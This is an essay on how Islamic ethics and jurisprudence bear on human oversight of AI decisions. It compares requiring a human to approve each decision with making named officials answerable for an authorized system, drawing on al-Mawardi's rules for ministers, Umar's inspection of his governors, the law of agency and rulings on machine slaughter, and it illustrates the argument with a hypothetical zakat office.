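# Oversight of Every AI Decision versus Ultimate Answerability for AI Systems

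## The question, its Islamic source and three places for a human

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means keeping people in a position to check, correct or stop what an AI system does. Islamic ethics approaches the subject through an older rule that whoever holds power over other people will answer to God for how they use it, and cannot pass that responsibility to anyone else. A public office that distributes zakat, the alms that Muslims of sufficient means owe each year, might receive 600 applications a day and have an AI system read each one and decide whether to pay. The rule leaves the office's director a choice between requiring an officer to sign every decision and letting decisions go out unsigned, with one named person answering for all of them.

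On the *per-decision view*, a human must judge and approve each consequential decision. On the *authorization view*, it is enough that identifiable people knowingly authorize the system and answer for its outcomes. Somebody is responsible under both views, but only the first requires that person to have judged the case.

### Trust, stewardship and the shepherd

The Arabic word *amanah* means a trust placed in a person, who must answer for it. A deposit left with a neighbour is an amanah, and so is public office. When Abu Dharr, a companion of the Prophet Muhammad, asked for a post, the Prophet refused, saying that Abu Dharr was weak and that office is an amanah that brings regret on the Day of Judgment to anyone who fails to fulfil it.

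The word *amanah* has its widest sense in Qur'an 33:72. God offers the trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, and they decline it out of fear. The human being takes it on, and God calls him unjust and ignorant. Classical commentators, including Ibn Kathir, understood the trust as the religious duties, with reward for keeping them and punishment for breaking them. On that reading, only a being that can obey or disobey can hold the trust. Jurists call such a being a *mukallaf*, a person with the reason and maturity to bear religious and moral duties. Writers on AI now use the word *amanah* too. *Preventing AI Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a framework for Indonesia, uses it to mean moral responsibility for the effects of using AI.

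*Khilafah*, or stewardship, means holding authority on earth on God's behalf and not as an owner. (The word also names the office of caliph.) The human rights commission (OIC-IPHRC) of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a body of 57 states, applied this idea to AI in its *Jeddah Declaration on the Guiding Principles of Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024). The declaration describes free will and intelligence as God's gifts to mankind as his "Viceregent" and calls for rules for AI to start from that belief. It also warns that automated decisions can blur the accountability of public officials.

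The third source is a hadith, a report of the Prophet's words, found in the collections of both al-Bukhari and Muslim. Each of you is a shepherd, the Prophet said, and each is responsible for a flock. His examples were a ruler over the people, a man over his household, a woman over her husband's house and children, and a servant over the master's property. The servant's case bears most directly on delegation, since the servant has charge of the property only because the master handed it over. The servant answers for it, but nothing in the hadith releases the master, who is also a shepherd, so both are answerable. If the master hands the property to a machine instead, there is no second person to answer for it.

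This is the principle of *non-transferable accountability*. A person entrusted with a task may hand it to another but must still answer for it. The Qur'an has a general form of the principle at 6:164, where no soul bears the burden of another. So the director of the zakat office may have a deputy, a contractor or a program sort applications, but must still answer for how they were sorted. The eleventh-century jurist al-Mawardi worked out how much a ruler may hand over, and to whom, in the case of caliphs and their ministers. The principle does not specify how closely the director should follow the work.

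### Two arguments about what answering requires

The per-decision view turns on what it takes to answer for a judgment. Its argument runs:

1. A person with authority over others must answer for every consequential judgment that falls under it.
2. To answer for a judgment is to give the reasons for it and to accept blame if they were bad ones.
3. Only someone who weighed the case can give those reasons as their own.
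4. An AI system cannot answer for anything.
5. Therefore a human must weigh and approve each consequential decision.

The authorization view begins from the authority and treats the single decision as one of its products:

1. A person with authority over others must answer for how they use it.
2. People use authority through instruments and deputies as well as in person.
3. An AI system is an instrument, because it cannot bear duties.
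4. People who put a system to work, knowing what it does, how it errs and how to stop it, have used their authority in doing so.
5. Therefore it is enough that identifiable people knowingly authorize the system and answer for its outcomes.

Each side can cite the tradition. In a hadith that Abu Dawud recorded, the Prophet speaks of three judges. The one who knows the truth and rules by it reaches Paradise. The one who knows it and rules against it goes to the Fire, and so does the one who rules in ignorance. The hadith makes no exception for ignorant judges who happen to be right, which counts against an officer who signs a refusal without opening the file, even if the refusal is correct. The per-decision view can also draw on contract law, which requires intention and consent for a valid contract. In *A Jurisprudential Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Islam*, Ashaari, Subri and colleagues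 (2026) raise the case of a robo-adviser, a program that trades on a client's behalf without anyone directly intending or consenting to each trade at the moment it is made. A defender of authorization would say that the client consented earlier by setting the program's terms, much as a person does when appointing an agent to buy and sell.

A saying attributed to the caliph Umar, who governed from Medina, supports the authorization view. He feared that if a stray sheep died on the bank of the Euphrates, God would question him about it. Umar would have made no decision about the sheep and never seen it, but he expected to answer for it because the territory was his.

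The obvious objection to the per-decision argument is that its third premise rules out too much. If only the person who weighed a case can answer for it, then no minister can answer for a department and no hospital director for a ward, yet the shepherd hadith plainly makes rulers answer for more than they personally decide. The per-decision side has a good reply. When a minister relies on a deputy, the deputy has weighed the case and can give reasons, feel shame and stand trial, and the minister answers in addition to the deputy. If a machine takes the deputy's place, no person below the minister can answer for the decision.

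The authorization argument is weakest at the word "knowingly" in its fourth premise. A director may know that the system wrongly refuses two applicants in a hundred and have no idea why it refused this widow. The director can give her an apology, and perhaps money, but not a reason for the refusal, because no person had one. Philosophers use *answerability* to mean the responsibility to give others an account, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum et al., 2026) connects it to the oversight of AI agents. If the director owes an account to the widow as well as to God and the ministry, citing the system's error rate will not be enough.

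Much of the disagreement is about what sort of thing the system is. A deputy must be fit to answer for its actions, and a machine is not. A tool needs no such fitness, but people normally direct a tool each time they use it, and nobody directed the system in the widow's case. Islamic law has an intermediate case, the riding animal, which moves by itself under a person's control and cannot answer for anything. Some jurists who have written on AI make this comparison.

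### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and regulators describe the possible arrangements by where the human stands relative to the system's cycle of decisions, or loop. In the zakat office they look like this:

- *Human in the loop*: the system cannot act in a given case until a person approves. No payment or refusal leaves the office before an officer has signed it.
- *Human on the loop*: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Decisions go out as the system makes them, and an officer at a screen can hold back any of them or shut the whole process down.
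- *Human out of the loop*: the system acts with nobody watching individual cases. The director sets the criteria beforehand, and auditors go through a sample of decisions every three months.

The per-decision view requires a human in the loop for anything consequential. The authorization view is compatible with all three positions, although a director who knows that the system errs badly may have a duty to choose a stricter one. The meaning of "human in the loop" varies. According to the *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024), the European Union's expert group on AI defines it as human intervention at every stage of the system's lifecycle. Those stages would include design and testing, and a person could intervene at all of them without ever seeing an application.

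Putting a human in the loop also doesn't guarantee that the human will judge each case. Suppose the office has two reviewing officers, and each receives 300 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which leaves ninety seconds per file. The screen shows the system's recommendation but not the applicant's debts or number of children. An officer who overturns more than a handful of recommendations has to explain why to a supervisor. The officers sign every decision, but their review changes almost none of the outcomes.

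This is *nominal oversight*, in which a review exists on paper but the reviewer lacks the time, the information or the power to change the outcome. An officer who has a whole morning for each file still provides only nominal oversight if the file leaves out the debts, or if the supervisor always sides with the system. Even a reviewer who has all three may accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias.

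Nominal oversight also puts the blame in the wrong place. According to *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025), the people responsible for an organisation's results must have both room for discretion and something to fear from punishment. Elish (2019) called people who have only the fear a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs a collision. The two officers fit this description. If a newspaper finds that the office has been turning away destitute families, the officers' names are on the refusals, but the name of the director who set the quota of 300 files is not. In terms of amanah, the director gave the officers a trust they had no means of keeping, and still has to answer for doing so.

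Defenders of authorization take this as a reason to drop the signatures and put the director's name on the real decision. The per-decision side can answer that the office should improve its reviews instead. With ten officers, each file would get seven and a half minutes. But the Qur'an (9:60) allows those who administer zakat to take their pay from it, so eight more salaries in this office could leave less for the applicants.

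Authorization can be just as much of a formality. A director who signs the purchase contract without reading the test results has authorized the system only on paper. If a director moves to another ministry when the errors come to light, that director has not answered for them. Judging a real arrangement therefore requires knowing who authorized the system, what they knew about it, whether anyone could reject an individual decision, and who answered when the system went wrong.

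### What Muslim institutions have said

The Islamic bodies and scholars who have written on AI mostly agree that humans must answer for what it does. The most authoritative of their texts, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), leaves open whether a human must approve each decision. The Academy is the OIC's body for *fiqh*, or Islamic jurisprudence. Its Council adopted the resolution in Doha at its session of 4–8 May 2025, ten months after the human rights commission asked the Academy to study AI.

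The Council ruled that developing and using AI is permissible by default, on six conditions:

1. Its purpose, use, funding and outcomes must be lawful.
2. It must bring benefit and prevent harm.
3. It must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
4. It must protect information and preserve public and private rights and freedoms.
5. It must not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation.
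6. Its use must be honest, transparent and properly documented.

None of the resolution's six conditions requires human approval of each decision. The resolution starts from permission, so a zakat office does not break any condition merely by letting its system decide alone. The condition about preventing harm could still require a reviewer wherever a system would do damage without one, which gives the per-decision view some support. The resolution supports the authorization view less than it might seem to, since no condition requires a named person to answer for the system either.

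The Council also recommended a study of whether AI may have legal personality, the status that lets a company own property and be sued in its own name. This open question matters a great deal for accountability. If a system had legal personality and a fund attached to it, victims might get compensation faster than by suing its makers, but the makers might also be able to shift blame onto the system.

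The Council had a text on human control in front of it. ICESCO, the Islamic world's organisation for education, science and culture, launched the Riyadh Charter with Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority in September 2024, and 53 ICESCO member countries approved it in March 2025, according to the abstract of the *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), republished in an academic journal. The principles ICESCO (2025) listed when it signed an agreement with the Saudi authority to implement the charter include "accountability and responsibility" and "humanity". ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024) is a more detailed guide prepared for a conference of education ministers. Its principles of governance cover human control over AI systems, accountability for their effects, and redress and compensation for harm. The guide is firm on accountability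 and redress but vague about control. A person can control a system by approving each output or by being able to turn it off, and the guide does not specify either.

ICESCO reported that senior scholars at Doha praised the charter and called for the session's final recommendations to include it. ICESCO's director-general chaired the committee that drafted the session's decisions. Even so, the Council only listed the charter among the documents it had reviewed, and did not include human control or accountability in its conditions.

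National texts are no more exact. In the human oversight principle, one of twelve in the United Arab Emirates' charter, the government refers to the "irreplaceable value of human judgment" and says oversight is for correcting errors and biases that may arise. The phrase about judgment sounds like a call for human oversight of every decision, but an auditor can correct errors three months later. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) shows a similar emphasis on human responsibility and control across the Gulf states' AI strategies, whereas the European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

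Mohammed Al-Issa, who heads the Muslim World League, came closer to the per-decision view in a speech in Fez in April 2026. He asked for limits on AI in high-risk areas, particularly where decisions are critical, and said final authority should remain with humans, according to Madhyamam's report *Muslim World League chief calls for global AI ethics framework*. Final authority, however, may mean only the power to overrule the AI.

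### The scholars at Doha

The scholars who wrote papers for the Doha session discussed the reasoning in more detail than the Council did in its resolution. Ashaari and colleagues reviewed all 33 of the session's papers on AI, written by scholars from 20 countries. They report that a majority of scholars reject AI as a legal subject, but the evidence for this is narrow because only eight papers focus on legal capacity. In all eight, the scholars argue that AI is not a mukallaf because it lacks reason, free will and moral awareness.

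They agree less about what might follow. Muhammad Akram Laldin of Malaysia set out three possibilities for AI: no legal capacity, a limited capacity to hold rights and obligations, or a capacity to perform valid legal acts in some settings. He would consider recognising AI's role in commercial dealings such as automated contracts, but not in matters that call for intention and moral awareness, and he leaves religious responsibility with the people who create, own and use the system. In a paper on liability, Badr al-Hasan al-Qasimi of India cautiously proposed legal personality for AI. The Council's request for a study therefore reflects a continuing disagreement, though most of the scholars are on one side.

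Six papers discuss responsibility, and all six reject moving it from people to machines. Seven discuss compensation, and their reasoning is the most useful to the authorization view. Ahmad al-Haddad of the UAE and al-Hasan Jara of Benin compare AI to a riding animal: whoever controls it pays for the damage it does, just as a rider pays for what the horse tramples even though he does not approve each step. Others divide liability by cause, with the manufacturer paying for defects in the system and the user for careless use. But these arguments concern only who pays, and a person can owe compensation without having done anything blameworthy. They cannot by themselves show that the rider has met every duty that comes with an amanah.

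The liability papers also draw on an old distinction between the *direct agent* (*mubashir*), whose own act produces a result, and the *indirect cause* (*mutasabbib*), who sets up the conditions for it. Under the usual maxim, the direct agent is liable when both are present. Applied literally to the zakat office, this would leave the widow without compensation, because the machine issued the refusal and has nothing to pay her with. Muhammad Nuh al-Qudah of Jordan, writing on responsibility, avoids this result by treating the machine as only a technical cause and the human as the direct agent in law. That description is strained when no human took part in the decision, but it makes someone who can pay liable. Ashaari and colleagues concede that autonomous systems blur this distinction, and suggest considering who had control, who could foresee the harm and who benefited.

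Mohammed Ghaly, a scholar of Islamic bioethics at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, stated the shared ground plainly in The Muslim News' *AI & Healthcare Ethics*. He said that "the machine has no accountability" and that a hospital cannot discipline an AI by suspending it for two months. He added that managers answer for what happens even when the mistakes are not their own, which is very nearly the authorization view. But he also expects responsibility to spread from the doctor to a group that includes programmers and data scientists. The larger that group grows, the harder it becomes to find the identifiable person the authorization view requires.

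The clearest demand for a human in the Doha papers concerns fatwas, the opinions that a qualified scholar gives on questions of religious law. Qism Allah Abd al-Ghaffar of Sudan holds that a fatwa from an AI is invalid without human supervision. In July 2026 an Egyptian fatwa official similarly ruled out relying on AI alone to interpret the Qur'an, as Shorouk News reported in *أمين عام الفتوى* (2026). The reason is that a fatwa's weight comes from the scholar who vouches for it. A decision on zakat is somewhat similar, since the officer must apply the Qur'an's own categories of need to a particular family. The refusal of a parking permit is much less so, and a jurist could consistently demand a human judge for the zakat decision while accepting a named director for the permit.

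## What a caliph may delegate to his ministers

A caliph was answerable for an empire but could personally decide very little of what happened in it. Al-Mawardi, who served the Abbasid caliphs in Baghdad as an envoy, worked out which decisions a caliph could delegate to a minister (a *wazir*, or vizier) and what he still had to do afterwards. Al-Mawardi and the other jurists who discussed delegation were writing about men, so applying their rules to software is an extrapolation, and it is strained at one point.

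His rules also describe how government ought to work more than how it did. Nafis (1993) recounts in *The Concept of the Imamate in the Works of al-Mawardī* that the Buyids, a dynasty of military rulers, had taken over the vizierate and left the caliph as little more than a pensioner. The caliph al-Qa'im revived the office only in 1045, while trying to win back his authority. Earlier, Harun al-Rashid had told his vizier Yahya that he was handing over responsibility for his subjects and would not deal with such matters himself. He later complained that he could not get a dirham from the treasury without the consent of Yahya's family. Nafis thinks experiences like this probably led al-Mawardi to insist that a minister keep the caliph informed.

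### The minister who decides and the minister who carries out

The *minister of delegation* (*tafwid*) runs affairs by his own judgment. Al-Mawardi's *The Appointment of Wazirs (1/3)* (2014), the first part of an English translation of his chapter on ministers, argues that a caliph may appoint one. Moses asked God to make his brother Aaron a partner in his task (Qur'an 20:29–32), and if a prophet may have such a minister, a caliph certainly may. The chapter adds that a caliph cannot deal with everything directly, and that a second person makes him less likely to err.

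This minister must meet every condition for being caliph except descent. He has to be a *mujtahid*, a jurist able to reach legal rulings by his own reasoning, because he will issue and enforce such rulings. He also needs deep experience of war and the land tax, since he will handle some of that work himself and appoint people to do the rest. Al-Mawardi argues that a man who cannot do this work will not find capable people to do it for him. Similarly, a zakat office director who could not judge an application is badly placed to tell whether a supplier's system judges applications well.

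The caliph must also appoint the minister in clear words, not by custom alone, and those words must give him both general authority and the right to act in the caliph's place. "Look to what is mine" is not a valid appointment, because it could mean inspecting the caliph's affairs, carrying them out or taking them over. Plenty of software would fail this test. An office might buy a program to sort its files, start relying on its suggestions, and find two years later that the program is settling cases although nobody decided that it should.

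The *minister of execution* (*tanfidh*) has a much smaller job. According to al-Mawardi's *The Appointment of Wazirs (2/3)* (2014), this minister carries out the caliph's orders, announces appointments and brings news. He needs only permission, not a formal contract, and he need not be learned, because he decides nothing. The qualities he does need include honesty, a good memory, quick understanding and freedom from greed. If he takes part in the caliph's deliberations, he also needs experience.

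Al-Mawardi's *The Appointment of Wazirs (3/3)* (2014) sets out the powers that separate the two offices. Only the minister of delegation may judge cases, appoint officials, send out armies and spend treasury money. He must therefore be a free man, a Muslim and knowledgeable in both the law and the work. The minister of execution may be a non-Muslim subject. Nafis reports that al-Juwayni, a later jurist of the same century, called that last ruling an unforgivable mistake, partly because he did not trust the information non-Muslims gave. Al-Juwayni was prejudiced, but he had noticed that a minister who decides nothing can still steer the caliph's decisions by controlling what he hears. A program that only summarises applications for an officer can steer the officer's decisions in the same way.

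### Reporting, inspecting and reversing

According to al-Mawardi, the minister of delegation may act without prior approval, but he must keep the caliph informed of what arrangements he has made, what he has carried out and whom he has appointed, so that he does not become the ruler in all but name. The caliph must keep inspecting the minister's work, endorsing what is correct and stopping what is not, because the government of the community remains entrusted to the caliph.

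This arrangement fits neither view of oversight in its simplest form. The caliph answers for thousands of decisions he never approved, so a ruler can be answerable for a decision without approving it. But he must do more than appoint a good minister, so the simplest authorization view fails too. Al-Mawardi's rules also do not show that the caliph could have done without a human judge in each case, because the minister was that judge.

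The caliph may overrule some of his minister's decisions but not others. He may replace a governor whom the minister appointed, change the preparations for an army or run a war differently. Al-Mawardi reasons that a caliph may change his own plans, and so all the more his minister's. But the caliph may not undo a legal judgment that the minister has properly carried out, or a transfer of property to its rightful owner. If the minister lawfully awards a disputed house to one claimant, for example, the caliph cannot take it back just because he would have weighed the testimony differently. Nafis reads the rule as protecting only decisions that accord with the law. Under it, a zakat director would leave a sound payment alone but could still correct a decision that wrongly refused a widow.

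Inspecting a decision afterwards is of little use when the harm is permanent. A caliph may redirect an army, but he cannot undo yesterday's battle or restore a hand that an executioner has cut off. Reports about Ali, the fourth caliph and the first imam of the Shi'a, make roughly this distinction. In the collection *Imam Ali and Political Leadership*, he tells Malik al-Ashtar to investigate a judge's decisions frequently, which is inspection after the fact. He gives the judge Shurayh a stricter order not to carry out retaliation or the divinely fixed penalties without informing him. The order also covers "the rights of Muslims", a phrase that could include almost any case, and a report from the imam Ja'far al-Sadiq extends it to every verdict. Informing someone is less than asking permission, but a ruler who hears of an execution beforehand can stop it. The case for overseeing every AI decision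 is therefore strongest for acts that nobody can reverse.

### The tenth duty

Al-Mawardi also listed ten public duties of a caliph, which IslamQA's *Role of the khaleefah of the Muslims* sets out in full. They include settling disputes, collecting zakat without frightening people, paying stipends on time and appointing honest officials. The tenth requires the caliph to supervise affairs himself. He must not rely on delegation to free himself for pleasure, or even for worship, since men who seem trustworthy and sincere may betray or cheat him.

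The proof text is Qur'an 38:26, where God makes David a successor (*khalifa*) on earth and tells him to judge between people in truth and not to follow his desire, which would lead him astray. Al-Mawardi concludes that God did not allow David to delegate without supervising. The verse does not mention delegation, so the reader has to supply the connection. God commands David himself to judge, and a ruler who hands the judging to others so that he can enjoy himself is following his desire, which the verse forbids. Al-Mawardi goes further than the verse by also ruling out neglect for the sake of worship, which is a respectable reason. He then applies the duty to everyone who has others in their care, citing the shepherd hadith.

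The caliph's duty to supervise affairs directly probably means that he must look at the work itself and not just take his deputy's word for it. Alone, the duty could suggest the per-decision view, but the same book lets a minister judge cases without asking. Nafis finds the same pattern between ministers and their subordinates in al-Mawardi's separate book on the vizierate. The minister may give subordinates some independence in particular matters if he keeps supervising them, and he may not punish a mistake until he has checked what it was and what caused it.

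The tenth duty concerns treachery, and a program has no loyalty to betray, but treachery was only one of al-Mawardi's grounds for oversight. The caliph must inspect even an honest minister, because the community is entrusted to the caliph. A program can also go wrong without ill will, for instance when the ministry redesigns the application form and the system starts to misread the box for debts.

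### How Umar checked his governors

A saying attributed to the caliph Umar puts the point more sharply than al-Mawardi does. In as-Sallabi's *'Umar ibn al-Khattab*, a modern biography, Umar asks the people around him whether he would have done his duty if he appointed the best man he could find and commanded him to be just. When they say yes, Umar disagrees: "not until I see how he does". As-Sallabi takes this exchange from a modern study of Umar's administration, so it is better evidence of how Muslim writers now understand the duty than of Umar's exact words.

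The biography, an admiring one, also describes how Umar went about seeing. He gave governors a free hand in local affairs and then watched them through several channels that they did not control:

- Ten men of Kufa brought him the city's land tax and swore that nobody had been wronged in collecting it.
- His mail carriers invited people in the provinces to send him letters, which the governor could not read.
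- Muhammad ibn Maslamah, his general inspector, investigated complaints on the spot.
- At the yearly pilgrimage, Umar asked anyone whom a governor had mistreated to stand up.

On one such occasion a man stood up and said that his governor had given him a hundred lashes. The governor had no good answer, so Umar told the man to retaliate. Amr ibn al-As, who governed Egypt, objected that this would become a habit, and the governor settled with the man for two hundred dinars, two for each lash. If a program had been in the governor's place, the office could still have paid the money, but Umar could not have let the man retaliate in kind.

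Some of the methods look better than others. When some men of Kufa accused their governor, Sa'd ibn Abi Waqqas, Umar investigated even though he thought they were acting in bad faith and a Persian army was gathering. Muhammad ibn Maslamah went round the city's mosques asking people about Sa'd, with Sa'd beside him. Few people will speak freely about a governor who is standing in front of them, so the sealed letters were probably a better source. As-Sallabi, however, presents the openness of the questioning as a merit.

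Umar is also supposed to have said that if he heard that a governor had wronged someone and did not replace the governor, then he himself had wronged that person. The rule is demanding, but a ruler could avoid responsibility under it by arranging not to hear of wrongs. Umar's plans suggest that he saw this problem. Before his death he planned to spend a year travelling, with two months in each of several regions, because people had needs that his agents did not pass on to him.

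The zakat office could do something similar with its current staff. Suppose it takes fifteen minutes to read a file properly. The two officers who now sign 300 files each a day could instead read sixty between them, chosen at random, which is one decision in ten. If the system wrongly refuses two applicants in every hundred, it makes twelve such mistakes a day, and about one of them will turn up in the sample. Within a few weeks the officers would have a fair idea of which kinds of families the system wrongly refuses. The other eleven mistakes each day would go unnoticed unless the applicants could appeal to someone outside the office.

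### When an agent may appoint another agent

The problem of the overloaded official also arises in private law. A *wakil* is an agent appointed to act for someone else, for instance to sell a house or collect a debt. Kisbet (2023) used the standard manuals of the four Sunni law schools to compare their answers on whether the agent may pass the job on. By default the agent may not, because the principal chose that agent and trusted their judgment. Kisbet cites Ibn Qudamah's *al-Mughni*, a manual of the Hanbali school, among other works for this rule. An agent who appoints someone else against the principal's instructions pays for any loss.

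The schools differ on whether an agent may delegate work that turns out to be more than he can do when the principal has not mentioned delegation. The Shafi'is, al-Mawardi's own school, permit it out of necessity, so the agent may hand on only the part that is beyond him or unusually hard. The Malikis say much the same of an agent with a specific task, and allow helpers when there is too much to do. The Hanbalis let the agent hand over the whole job even if only part of it is too much for him. The Hanafis do not permit delegation on these grounds because, in their view, the principal agreed to one person's judgment and people's judgments differ. They consider the agent's belief that a substitute would do better irrelevant. Kisbet sides with them, since a principal may care more about who does the work than about how well it goes.

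These differences would matter in the zakat office. If its officers can properly judge 60 of the day's 600 applications, the Shafi'i rule would require them to keep those 60 and let them delegate the other 540. The Hanbali rule would let them delegate all 600. The Hanafi rule would require the director to ask the ministry first, unless it had already said something like "act as you see fit", which the Hanafis count as permission.

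Kisbet reports a Hanafi ruling on zakat itself. A man appoints an agent to give his zakat to someone entitled to it, the agent appoints another without telling him, and that agent appoints a third. If the money reaches a poor person, the man has paid his zakat, even though he approved none of the later appointments. So the school that is strictest about sub-agents accepts a long chain of delegation here, because the last agent's act is the one that counts. But the ruling covers only a payment that arrived, so it doesn't address the case of a widow whom the third agent turned away.

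Passing on the work does not always pass on the risk, either. In another Hanafi example, an agent sends someone else to collect a debt and the money is lost on the way. The principal can claim the money from the first agent. If the debtor claims it from the second agent instead, the second can recover it from the first. Either way, the first agent bears the loss, unless the second was someone close and trusted, such as a family member, who lost the money through no fault of their own.

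### A machine in the minister's place

All of this assumes that the person given the work is fit to do it. The Shafi'is and Hanbalis require a sub-agent to be trustworthy. A minister of delegation must first be a mukallaf (legally responsible for his acts) and then a mujtahid (learned enough to reach his own legal rulings). Al-Mawardi's *Ahkam as-Sultaniyya, 6, Administration de la Justice*, an English text of the chapter on judges, explains why. A child is not responsible for his own acts, so it would be even more wrong for him to judge others. A responsible adult who lacks legal learning cannot judge either. If a ruler appoints him anyway, his rulings are void even when they are correct, and both he and the ruler have done wrong.

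The strongest objection to using al-Mawardi in support of automated decisions is his rule that a right answer does not make up for an unqualified judge. Under this rule, it would not help a supplier to show that its system agrees with expert jurists in 99 cases out of 100. Abu Hanifa was less strict and let a ruler appoint a judge who was not a mujtahid, provided he consulted others, but that judge was still a responsible adult. Al-Mawardi also wanted a ruler to know a candidate's abilities, or test them, before appointing him. The Prophet questioned Mu'adh before sending him to Yemen but did not question Ali, whom he already knew. An office can test a program in this way, but al-Mawardi was testing for learning in someone who could already bear duties.

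The minister of execution needs no learning, so his office looks like an easier fit for a program that only carries out a decision the director has already made, such as paying a fixed sum to everyone below a certain income. But that minister may not judge cases, and a system that reads a family's letter and weighs its debts against its income is judging a case. Such a system does the work of the minister of delegation with fewer qualifications than the minister of execution needs.

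Pairing the system with an officer may not solve this. Al-Mawardi allowed a caliph to appoint two ministers of delegation who share one jurisdiction and can act only when they agree. If they disagree, the matter goes to the caliph. If one follows the other while still thinking him wrong, the decision falls outside their authority, because a minister may not carry out what he does not judge correct. By analogy, an officer who thinks the system has misjudged a family, but signs anyway to avoid a dispute with a supervisor, has not validly agreed. Al-Mawardi doesn't discuss a man who signs without forming an opinion, but it is hard to see how he could have counted that as agreement.

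A defender of the authorization view can answer that the comparison with ministers is wrong because an AI system is an instrument, not a deputy. But al-Mawardi let a caliph leave decisions unapproved because a qualified person was making them, so a defender who says the system is not a deputy can no longer cite that permission. All 600 decisions a day also become the director's own, and the director needs a judge's qualifications to make them. The defender can still argue that setting careful criteria in advance is a way of judging many cases at once. That may be right for a simple income limit, but it is much less convincing when the director could not have predicted how the system would interpret a widow's letter.

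The duty to inspect applies under either description. If a caliph must check the work of a minister who is learned, experienced and afraid of God, a director has more reason to check a system that is none of these. The duty to report is harder to apply to an AI system. A program can log every decision, but it will not alert the director to a doubtful one, so someone on the staff has to read the log and report any problems.

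## Machine slaughter and the words said over each bird

Al-Mawardi's ministers and the agents of private law were all people, but modern jurists have had to rule on a machine, the mechanical blade used in industrial poultry plants. Islamic law requires whoever slaughters an animal to say God's name over it, and the blade cuts faster than anyone can speak. The jurists had to decide whether a person must say the words for every cut or may say them once for a whole run. This question is close to the disagreement between the per-decision view and the authorization view.

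None of them was writing about AI. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy addressed both AI and slaughter at its 2025 session in Doha, but its AI resolution did not connect the two. An Al-Azhar University study, *Liability for Harm Resulting from the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, compares AI with animals, but only to work out who is liable for harm. Using the slaughter rulings to think about AI is therefore an extrapolation, and parts of it fail.

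### The rule and the rotating blade

The Qur'an (6:121) forbids Muslims to eat meat over which nobody has pronounced God's name. The slaughterer usually says "Bismillah, Allahu akbar" ("In the name of God, God is greatest"). He must also be a Muslim, a Jew or a Christian, and must cut the throat with something sharp. In the Hanafi, Maliki and Hanbali schools, the meat is unlawful if he deliberately omits the invocation. Shafi'is usually consider the invocation only recommended. In his fatwa *Mechanical Animal Slaughter*, al-Kawthari argues that even al-Shafi'i would not have excused a man who habitually omitted it.

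Classical jurists tied the words to a particular animal, according to the rulings collected in Taqi Usmani's *The Islamic Laws of Animal Slaughter*. If a man says God's name over one sheep and then slaughters another, nobody may eat the second. Nor may anyone eat the sheep if he looks at a flock, says the words and only then picks one out. He may change knives or drink some water between speaking and cutting, but may not leave a long gap. But if he lays one sheep on top of another and kills both with a single stroke, one invocation covers them both. The jurists required one invocation for each act of slaughter, so whether a single invocation can cover a machine's run for the day depends on whether that run is one act or thousands.

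In a modern plant, workers hang live chickens by the legs from a moving line. The line often carries them through electrified water, which stuns them, and then past a spinning blade that cuts the throats it reaches. Al-Kawthari says one line can carry up to 140 birds a minute. In *A Research on Mechanical Slaughter*, Faraz ibn Adam answers a questioner who mentions machines that kill up to 100,000 chickens a day. A line running at 140 birds a minute would take about twelve hours to kill that many.

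The blade also misses some birds or cuts them in the wrong place, because chickens move and come in different sizes. Ul Haq (2012), in *The Fiqh of mechanical slaughter*, a paper for a conference of imams in Los Angeles, estimates that this happens with five to ten per cent of birds.

### One invocation for a whole run

Saudi Arabia's Standing Committee, which issues official fatwas, lets the operator of a slaughtering machine say the words once for all the birds it kills in one continuous stretch. IslamQA's *How is “Bismillah” to be said when slaughtering chickens* quotes its rulings. The operator must be a Muslim, a Jew or a Christian, must intend to slaughter the birds, and must speak as he starts the machine. In the same fatwa, the committee requires a man who slaughters by hand to say the words over each chicken, because each is separate. Chickens on hooks are also separate, so the committee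 was presumably counting the slaughterer's actions, since the operator throws one switch for the whole stretch but a man working by hand makes a new cut for each bird.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Animal Slaughters* (1997) takes the same position more reluctantly. The Council preferred slaughter by hand but allowed machines for poultry, with one invocation for each uninterrupted run. It ruled out recorded invocations and required the person performing the slaughter to say the words, but did not specify who that person is when a machine makes the cut.

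India's Islamic Fiqh Academy held two seminars on the subject and could not agree. Ul Haq reports that most of the scholars thought only the first bird after the invocation was lawful. They did not object to machinery itself, since they would have accepted a device with enough knives to kill all the birds at the same instant. A few scholars rejected even the first bird because a machine had killed it. A third group, which included the academy's founder, regarded the continuous run as a single act and accepted every bird, which could mean 100,000 from one machine on a busy day.

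Muhammad Sulayman al-Ashqar, who sat on Kuwait's fatwa council, defended the single invocation on grounds of hardship. A man who slaughters 1,200 chickens an hour would have to say the words every three seconds. Al-Ashqar thought this would exhaust him, and the Qur'an (22:78) says God has placed no hardship on people in religion. The Kuwaiti council therefore accepted one invocation for a continuous run, to be repeated after a pause. But al-Ashqar's example is a man slaughtering by hand, and the Standing Committee would not give him this concession. The hardship also comes from a pace the plant chose. An employer who sets a quota of 1,200 birds an hour can hire a second slaughterman, just as the director of the zakat office can hire more officers.

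Ibn Uthaymin, a Saudi scholar, took a position between one invocation per bird and one per run. He required the operator to say the words over a specified batch. If a thousand chickens hang ready, the operator may say them once and start the machine, but he must say them again for the next thousand. Ibn Uthaymin compared this to a man who says God's name, shoots into a flock and brings down twenty birds. On a line that kills 140 a minute, a batch of a thousand lasts about seven minutes, so 100,000 chickens would need a hundred invocations, which is not much work. The operator always speaks over birds that are in front of him, whereas under the Standing Committee's rule some of the birds his words are meant to cover may still be on a lorry.

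Applied to an AI system, Ibn Uthaymin's rule would distinguish approving its use on today's 600 applications from approving its use on next year's applications. A director can check today's applications for anything unusual before starting the system, but nobody can check applications that have not yet been submitted.

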